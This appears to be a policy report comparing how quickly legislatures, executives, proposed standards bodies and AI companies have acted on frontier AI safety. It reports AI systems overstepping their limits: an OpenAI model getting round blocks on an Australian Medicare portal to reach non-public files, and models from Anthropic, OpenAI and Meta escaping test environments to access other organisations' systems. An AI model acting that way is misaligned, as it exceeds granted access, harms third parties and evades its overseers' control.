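Hassabis's essay had already prompted the companies to discuss a safety standards body, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also dates the discussions to before September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

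OpenAI's position changed over the summer. In June, the company argued in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the world needed more than voluntary commitments, and asked for a federal framework. On 9 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) to build voluntary industry standards "with or without government support". He said these would complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them. Six days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

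### What SAFA would do

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to set up the body without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

李 lists four planned functions for SAFA. It would support outside testing of models before deployment, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for independent auditors. The third function could matter more than it sounds, because a promise to "test for dangerous capabilities" means little until someone specifies which tests to run, how much effort to put into them and what result should delay a launch.

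The companies had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, which already does some testing. Some members of the planning group doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted additional tests. If both bodies tested the same model without coordinating, the developer would have to support two sets of examiners in the weeks before a launch.

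SAFA's membership was also undecided. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment, and the planners did not expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open models. Some people feared that SAFA would become a barrier to competitors, who would have to meet standards they had no part in writing. But if a standard did not cover a capable developer, that developer's users and their potential victims would be unprotected.

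The largest gap is in enforcement. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies based the plan on FINRA but had not set out SAFA's powers to enforce its standards. Unlike FINRA, SAFA would have voluntary membership and no supervisor to back its rules. It might still expel a member or publish the results of a failed audit, but a company could resign to avoid both. On current plans, SAFA is closer to a voluntary industry forum with stricter standards than to a supervised SRO.

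Thomas had suggested a stopgap that would keep the government involved. The president could use the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and shield it from antitrust claims. The developers' body would submit testing guidelines to CAISI for approval, and federal agencies would buy AI only from companies that followed the resulting standards.

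The planners had discussed well-known candidates to lead SAFA, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. According to 李, they had not yet approached some of the candidates. Since September, there has been no public sign that SAFA has hired a chief executive, adopted a standard or opened, so it is unlikely to be working before the end of 2026, as Hassabis had hoped it would be.

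### Auditors that compete for business

A government could license several private bodies that compete for clients, instead of relying on one. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed this idea in their papers on regulatory markets.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). AI companies could seek certification from a government-authorised private body, and those certified would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which Ball co-wrote, argues for rigorous outside assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices.

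Ball's bargain gives companies a reason to join voluntarily, but only if they fear being sued. People whom a certified model helped to injure might also lose the right to compensation. California's SB 813 lost a similar bargain before it passed, but Lehane still supported the bill, along with AB 1405, which would require AI auditors to register and meet independence and transparency standards.

Competition between licensed regulators could speed up the revision of tests. Each regulator can introduce a new test without persuading its rivals or waiting for the government, and if they try different methods, the best one may emerge sooner. But a regulator that discovers a flaw in a client's model has little commercial reason to tell its competitors. And if its new test is expensive, the client may move to a regulator that doesn't require it.

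The government is supposed to catch lax regulators by looking at outcomes. This works for common harms but works poorly for rare catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator allows a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a lax one allows 2%. Over five years, the chance of no catastrophe is about 95% under the strict regulator and about 90% under the lax one. The government could hardly tell them apart by their results, so it would have to inspect their methods too.

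### A public regulator

Amodei would give the main role to government. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the agency he wants with the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, and reports that the agency could block a model's release from its first day of operation. Under Hassabis's plan, the body would gain that power only after a voluntary phase of unknown length. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, prefers an international forum, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries as well as companies.

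*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the fullest design for a public regulator. The regulator would cover developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. As under Google's plan, each developer would publish a safety framework, but it would have to meet minimum federal standards. The regulator alone would set those standards, though developers could advise on them.

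ARI distinguishes two kinds of examination. Compliance examiners check whether a developer follows its own framework, and adequacy examiners check whether the framework is good enough. Google's procedural audits would check only compliance. Under ARI's plan, the government would start by doing both kinds and could later share the compliance work with accredited private auditors, but it would never delegate the adequacy work.

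ARI expects government to have enough expertise but perhaps not enough staff to examine every developer continuously. It suggests placing the examiners under a national laboratory's special hiring and pay rules, which partly answers the argument that only a private body can pay for talent. Developers would pay the private auditors through a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. In the final phase, the developer would choose one auditor for each type of risk and the government would assign another. With a second auditor checking the same work, an auditor could no longer protect its business by pleasing the developer.

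Senior officials could immediately halt the development or use of a model to address dangers that the standards did not anticipate. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The restrictions imposed by the June directive against Anthropic lasted eighteen days. Under this rule, the government would have had to go to court within 72 hours to keep them in force.

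The plan also has weaknesses. Safety margins could never fall below the previous cycle's level. This would prevent companies from weakening their promises, but it could slow the removal of a test that is no longer useful, because the regulator would first have to show that dropping it left the public no less safe. More importantly, the plan needs an act of Congress, and ARI would let the whole system expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

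### Which stages would each design speed up?

The table compares each design with a legislature that writes every safety rule into a statute. It leaves out the Bessent plan because too little is known about it. The judgements are estimates based on the designs, since none of these bodies has operated.

| Design | Noticing | Agreeing a rule | Making it binding | Getting companies to comply | Revising |
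|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, voluntary phase | Faster | Faster | No change | No change | Faster |
| Google, procedural audits | Little change | Little change | No change | Slightly faster | Little change |
| Thomas | Faster | Faster | Faster after a statute | Faster | Faster |
| SAFA | Faster among members | Faster | No change | Unclear | Probably faster |
| Licensed auditors | Mixed | Faster | Faster after a statute | Faster if licences are at risk | Faster |
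| ARI | Faster | Faster | Faster after a statute | Faster | Depends on the review cycle |

The proposed bodies would learn of risks in different ways. Hassabis's proposal relies on tests shortly before release, which can miss a danger that appears during training or in-house use. Thomas would have safety officers from each company sit on a joint committee that could take a warning straight to the SRO's board. ARI would require quarterly reports on how far developers have automated their own AI research, and a further report within four business days of any major change. SAFA's incident rules could spread news quickly among its members, but they depend on companies reporting their own failures.

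Most of the designs would help experts agree on and revise rules, because they would no longer have to wait for a new statute each time. The exception is Google's first phase, in which each company writes its own framework and nobody has to agree on a common one.

The designs differ most at the third stage. The bodies proposed by Thomas and ARI could make a rule binding on every covered developer, but only after Congress has acted. The same is true of licensed auditors if companies have to use them. Hassabis's body and SAFA could start sooner because membership would be voluntary at first. The difference may not matter for a member that already intends to follow the rules. But if Meta or an open-model developer stayed out and released a model that would have failed SAFA's tests, SAFA could publish a warning, while only a public authority could order the company to withdraw the model.

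## How quickly have governments acted on frontier AI?

Governments have taken anywhere from a few hours to more than five years to act on frontier AI. The European Union took 63 months from proposing its AI law to gaining the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. California's first frontier AI law took effect twelve months after a senator introduced the bill. The US Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in one evening, but it published fewer reasons for its action than the EU or California did for theirs.

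### Four laws and a veto

The times in the table run from the first formal step, usually the bill's introduction, and are rounded to whole months. The Illinois times start later, from the state Senate vote, so they are too short to compare directly with the others.

| Law | First formal step | Enacted | Duties begin | Months to enactment | Months to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) | 37 | 51 (63 for fines) |
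| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never | None | None |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 9 | 12 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 9 | 22 |
| Illinois SB 315 | May 2026 (Senate vote) | July 2026 | January 2027 (audits from January 2028) | 1 | 7 (19 for audits) |

The European figure is a little unfair because the Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use, such as in hiring or credit scoring, and put no duties on general-purpose models. Negotiators added those duties later, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made them urgent. The duties took effect 32 months after that release, and the power to fine 44 months after it. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

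In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties on high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. One reason was that the supporting technical standards were not ready. The Commission had asked Europe's standards organisations to deliver them by April 2025. These organisations are private associations, so part of the delay came from private technical experts after the legislature had finished its work.

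The American states moved faster, partly by copying each other. Illinois was the third state to regulate large frontier developers, after California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its definitions and thresholds closely follow the two earlier laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state Senate passed the bill on 22 May 2026 (*Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*, 2026). MeriTalk reported that the House approved it by 110 votes to none and that it reached the governor on 26 June. The governor signed it on 6 July, 45 days after the Senate vote. But a mistake in the shared template now has to be corrected in three legislatures.

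Much of the delay in these states comes after the legislature votes. More than half of New York's 22 months fall between the governor's signature and the date the first duty takes effect. The Illinois duties take effect in two stages, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), and the audits that make the law distinctive start in the second. Legislatures allow this time so that companies can prepare and agencies can hire. A private body that could impose real penalties would probably have to do the same.

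### California's lost year

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI, in February 2024, and the legislature passed it that August. It could have become law in January 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system and did not consider whether the system was used in a high-risk setting (Governor Gavin Newsom's office, 2024).

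Newsom asked a group of academics for advice instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which they published in June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law exactly a year after the veto and took effect on 1 January 2026. The veto therefore delayed legislation by 12 months, and the whole effort took 23 months.

SB 53 also required less than SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire outside auditors. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the legislature weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. The bill went from introduction to signature in nine months, which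 is quick, but a stricter bill would have given its opponents more to oppose.

### How long did the experts take?

The EU's AI Act sets general duties for developers and leaves the details of how to meet them to a code of practice. Independent experts wrote the code, so it is the best available test of how fast experts can agree on rules for frontier AI.

Work on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI began on 30 September 2024. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting, and nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and campaign groups commented. After three drafts, the chairs published the final text on 10 July 2025, more than nine months after they started and ten weeks after the deadline in the EU AI Act. Developers had 23 days to read it before their duties began.

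California's academics started one day before the European experts, when the veto was announced, and took a little under nine months to produce a non-binding report. Each group took about as long as the California legislature took to pass SB 53. The European experts needed forty weeks, compared with the ten weeks in which the staff and board of a self-regulatory organisation agreed on a rule in the invented water-plant example.

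The European code covers copyright and transparency as well as safety, and a private body with a dozen members would not have to read comments from a thousand people. Such a body could surely write a single test for hacking ability faster than the chairs wrote the whole code. But its first complete rulebook would take a similar amount of work, and if it consulted only its members, it would finish sooner by leaving out the people most likely to object. The legislature's nine months also understate the work involved, because Wiener could draw on what the academics had already done.

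Signing the code is voluntary. Meta declined in July 2025, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still meet the duties in the Act and show in some other way that they do. SAFA would have no such statute to rely on if a developer chose not to take part.

### What delegation adds

Rules can be updated faster when a legislature delegates the updates to an agency or official. California considered this twice but did not adopt it. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer in the same way. The final version of SB 53 instead directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), and only the legislature can adopt them.

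The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. If lawmakers act on them that year, the change will normally take effect on 1 January 2028. Because reviews are twelve months apart and each change takes twelve months to adopt, the law will reflect a flaw found at a random time after eighteen months on average.

That is slow, but the researcher would wait a month longer for a federal agency that reviewed its tests once a year and took the median thirteen months to make each change. The thirteen months start with the first public notice, so they exclude any time the agency spent drafting beforehand. Yackee and Yackee disagree with Pierce about how much of the delay procedure causes, but the length of the wait matters more than its cause to an AI company waiting for a rule.

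Delegation helps much more where the legislature seldom returns to a subject. California passes hundreds of substantive bills a year and can probably keep SB 53 current, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). Changing a federal law can take years even when most people agree it needs changing. The group therefore wants any federal version to let an agency adjust which models and developers the law covers, and which incidents they must report. These points also tend to delay bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills with the EU's AI Act and notes that small disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation.

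### What has SB 53 achieved?

The fullest assessment so far is the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which describes the law's main purpose as producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose their reasoning, and public bodies check these disclosures. Legislators can then base later laws on better information.

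The clearest result of SB 53 after ten months in force is that New York and Illinois adopted similar laws. Singer and colleagues call it a critical first step, but say California still needs more people able to evaluate models and needs to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. They say it also has to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building their successors. Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar both worked on the 2025 California report, so some of the writers are judging an approach they helped to devise, and their list of gaps is more persuasive than their praise for that reason.

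SB 53 mostly shortens the time it takes to notice risks. It gives officials more information about what companies are doing but does not set a safety standard that a company's framework has to meet.

### One objection in the Senate

Congress has not passed a comparable law. On 29 September 2026 Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Senator Ted Cruz's objection was enough to stop the bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

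Cruz could block the bill alone that day because Warner had asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that skips committee work, debate and a recorded vote. The bill did not yet have a number. Warner could still bring it back through the ordinary process, which takes months.

Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, and that he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. Warner replied that he had pared the bill down as far as possible and that every colleague he had spoken to in either party thought Congress needed to move.

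Other efforts were also stuck. Two weeks earlier, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had been pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On the day of Cruz's objection, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. In October, a bill that Cruz was working on with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar still looked far from a deal (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

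Several of these disputes were not technical. Congress had been divided over whether federal law should override state law since at least June, when a bipartisan draft proposed temporarily suspending certain state AI laws, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted. Technical experts could not settle that question for Congress. A voluntary private body can start work without resolving it, but will face it once the body needs a statute to make its rules binding.

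### The order of 2 June

The White House changed direction in a few weeks. On his first day in office, President Trump had cancelled his predecessor's AI order. By spring 2026, models that could find security flaws very quickly had alarmed his officials, who were considering a formal government review of new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

Even an executive order involves some bargaining. Trump cancelled a signing planned for 21 May because he disliked the text, PBS reported, and signed a revised version on 2 June. The rejected draft gave the government up to 90 days of access to a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. The signed order allows up to 30, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The negotiation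 added twelve days, while the equivalent in a legislature can easily take a year.

President Trump's executive order directed agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. It expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports Representative Don Beyer's complaint that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful review, and that the order gave no clear guidance on what to do after finding a threat.

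The framework was due within 60 days, by 1 August. On 4 August, companies including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington to review the current draft. The White House had no plans to publish it, according to *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called that decision "baffling". It was also unclear whether the text was final. The administration therefore took about nine weeks to go from an order to a document that companies could discuss, less than a quarter of the time the European experts took over their code. The European drafts, however, were all public.

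### What did the executive's speed cost?

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. For eighteen days, the controls had much the same effect as refusing a licence. The department already had the legal power to impose them and did not need to write a rule, publish a proposal or wait for comments. Anthropic said the department's letter gave no specifics.

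The department used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive goods away from foreigners, to withdraw a product from everyone. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that governments build up "regulatory debt" when they stretch laws written for other purposes to cover a new technology in this way, instead of passing one that fits. Each later measure then becomes harder to add, as with shortcuts in software. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to reduce this debt and establish a new expert agency.

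The administration was also inconsistent towards Anthropic. Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", in effect blacklisting it. Two months later, Axios reported that the White House was developing guidance to let agencies bypass the designation and use Anthropic's new models. The export controls began in June and had ended by July.

The voluntary system has since become closer to compulsory without any new law. ARI writes in its blueprint for a public regulator that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

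There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but officials could publish the rule that decides which models have to take them and what happens if they fail. Publishing it would not help anyone break into anything. While the rule is secret, a small developer cannot tell whether its next model needs approval, and outsiders cannot check whether two companies with similar models were treated the same.

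Fast executive action is also easy to reverse. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, unveiled in October, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Illinois will require audits a year later, from 1 January 2028. A president can drop such a deadline as quickly as he set it, whereas the Illinois legislature would have to pass another law.

### The Medicare portal

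On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. It got around blocks on a government website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, and reached files that were not public. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the model had obtained no personal details.

The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that it announced its response on 10 November. Of the 145 days between the breach and the plan, 75 to 104 passed before OpenAI told the government, depending on the day in September, and 41 to 70 passed afterwards. Ministers therefore could not have acted on the incident for more than half of that time, unless their own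 security staff had spotted the intrusion.

The company's share includes any time it took to notice what its model had done. If OpenAI had found the breach at once, a duty to report within 15 days of discovery, such as California's, could have brought the news to Canberra in early July. But California's duty covers only "critical" incidents, which the law defines mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk. A model that reads unpublished health statistics would probably not qualify. Warner's bill, which would give companies 30 days to report safety incidents, might have covered a breach like this one.

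Once it knew, Australia moved quickly at first. The government commissioned a rapid review, accepted all 18 of its recommendations and proposed six duties for frontier developers. Developers would have to control the security of their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and comply with standards as they change. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. The government plans more consultation before it introduces the legislation, and has not said when that will be. Even on reporting deadlines, the review recommended only that the government consider them. In terms of the five stages of response time, Australia has noticed the risk and begun to agree on a rule, but nothing yet requires OpenAI to behave differently there.

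A private body might have shortened the first part. If OpenAI had belonged to one with a strict reporting rule, other developers could have heard within days and checked their own agents for the same behaviour. The Australian government might also have heard sooner, but only if the body's rules required members to tell the victim.

### Can Congress act quickly?

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) argue in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Congress can move fast when it wants to. The two best-known examples from the past twenty years partly support this claim.

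In September 2008, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to rescue the financial system. The House of Representatives voted the plan down on 29 September, share prices fell sharply, and both chambers passed a revised version within four days. President George W. Bush signed it on 3 October, thirteen days after the Treasury's request. Congress passed the pandemic relief law of 2020, worth about $2 trillion, even faster. Senate Republicans published their bill on 19 March, the Senate passed a negotiated version 96 to 0 on 25 March, and it became law on 27 March.

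Congress passed both laws in response to disasters that were already happening. The first credible sign of the financial crisis came in August 2007, when mortgage losses began freezing investment funds, and the bank rescue passed more than a year later. The relief law passed about three months after the first reports of the virus. Some senators seem to expect AI to follow the same pattern. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, said in September that the Senate should return to Washington if a catastrophic AI event occurred before the election, and otherwise take the matter up after it, according to Roll Call. A law passed two weeks after an event such as the release of an engineered pathogen would be of little use.

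The two laws also mostly handed out money through departments that already existed. In 2008 Congress gave the Treasury wide discretion. The Treasury had planned to buy bad mortgage assets from banks, but eleven days after the law passed, it announced that it would buy shares in the banks instead, and it did not have to go back to Congress. Delegation worked this quickly because the Treasury already had staff and a legal power broad enough to allow the change, neither of which a new AI regulator would have at the start.

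### The proposals of November 2026

The November election gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Their Senate majority is four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Some incoming committee leaders have also lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take subjects away from their own committees.

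Members of Congress have now proposed three serious bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. Both of these bills rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, so far only a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities.

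Hashim and colleagues think the states are more likely to act quickly than Congress or an executive they call "capricious". On 18 November California published a report, commissioned by Governor Newsom, that recommends giving the state the power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work with the legislature on the report's recommendations from January. A bill passed in 2027 by the usual route would take effect on 1 January 2028, but an urgent bill passed by two-thirds of both houses can take effect as soon as the governor signs it.

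The SAFE AI Act has the same split between emergency powers and ordinary rules. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after eighteen months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the act's biggest problem. If Congress passed the act by the end of January 2027, at roughly the pace of 2008, most of its requirements would begin at the end of July 2028.

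## How quickly have AI companies acted together?

In 2023 and 2026, leading AI companies signed joint safety promises within about three months of the event that prompted them. The companies took longer to carry out the promises, and no official body checked whether they did. Companies acting alone made the quickest changes of 2026. OpenAI stopped some of its training within weeks of a serious incident, and Anthropic let outside evaluators into its offices the month after promising to.

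### What the Frontier Model Forum has done

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Most of its publications describe good practice, such as how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge or what a company's safety framework should contain. A member can endorse such a document without changing anything, especially if it describes what that member already does. In October 2023, the Forum also set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside researchers working on safety.

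In March 2025, twenty months after the Forum's founding, its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. This agreement required more of them, because a company that reports a weakness in its own model gives its competitors useful knowledge. In the hypothetical water-plant case, members heard about a new attack within a week, which is realistic only once such an agreement exists.

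Members share this information privately, so outsiders cannot measure how quickly they do so. The incidents of 2026 are not encouraging. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. All three companies belong to the Forum, but the public does not know whether the first to discover the problem warned the other two.

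### The White House commitments of 2023

On 4 May 2023 the White House met the heads of four AI companies. Eleven weeks later, on 21 July, seven companies signed eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Their promises included having insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), sharing information about risks, and protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

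The White House announced that the companies had chosen to start "immediately", but it set no deadline and appointed nobody to monitor them. The July text also covered only models more powerful overall than any then available, so it didn't apply to a new model slightly weaker than the best on the market. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the coverage to models more powerful than the company's own best.

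Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all sixteen signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded as in the original text. One indicator, for example, is whether the company offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws. A company scored one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. They counted evidence published up to the end of 2024, seventeen months after the first companies signed.

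The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The companies as a group scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

A score of zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to explain how they catch disloyal employees. Some signatories also mostly build products on other companies' models, so a promise to guard weights was hardly relevant to them. But the scores could also give companies too much credit, since some were already red-teaming before they signed. The study cannot show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state what evidence would count as compliance, and suggest that companies publish a report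 six months after signing.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, and each scored at least 60%. This is weak evidence that the Forum improved its members' conduct. All six had signed in the first round and had seventeen months to comply, while Apple had five. Two of the 30 indicators also concern a forum or similar mechanism for sharing information, so the members probably earned points just for belonging.

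### A deadline in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks describing which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing one. Four more companies joined later. The frameworks were due by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The original sixteen had almost nine months, about as long as California's legislature took to pass SB 53.

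The deadline seems to have helped. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks in the week before the summit or on its first day, and by March twelve of the twenty signatories had published one. But in July 2026, more than sixteen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral, a French developer, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer that had signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, to publish a full framework (*AI Safety Index*, 2026). The commitments contained no penalty for missing the deadline.

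Publishing a framework was also the easiest part to check. The Future of Life Institute found that even the more complete frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a launch. A company can publish such a framework on time without limiting what it does next.

### The accord of September 2026

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

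The accord describes four layers of control. A company's engineers monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently. Finally, a committee of independent board members receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

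Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties or penalties. In Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presents it as proof that the companies are accepting responsibility. The accord mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense, so it is compatible with both views.

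The accord originally had no dates. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force had adopted a charter by mid-October. The force agreed deadlines with the companies on 3 December. Each company has until 31 December to hire an auditor, form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

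Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors the companies hire have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so six companies could meet the January deadline with six different standards, some of them weak. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which is also the purpose of SAFA, the standards body that three of them are planning.

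The table gives the timing of each pledge in weeks. The start dates of the negotiations are not public, so the time to agree runs from an earlier event: the May 2023 meeting, the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on another company.

| Pledge | Signatories | Time to agree | Time to comply | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 7, later 16 | 11 weeks | No deadline | Academics, afterwards |
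| Seoul, 2024 | 16, later 20 | Up to 29 weeks | 38 weeks to publish a framework | Outside researchers |
| White House, 2026 | 6 | 9 to 13 weeks | 13 weeks to hire an auditor, 18 for internal standards | Each company's own auditor and board |

The Dumfries House Principles, from December 2026, are too new for anyone to have measured whether they have changed a company's conduct.

### How outside experts grade the companies

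The AI Safety Index rates how safe companies' practices are, regardless of what they have promised. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

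The best grade for sharing information was a B+. In existential safety, which covers plans to keep very capable systems under human control, no company scored above a C-. In terms of the five stages, companies are better at telling the public about risks than at showing they can control them.

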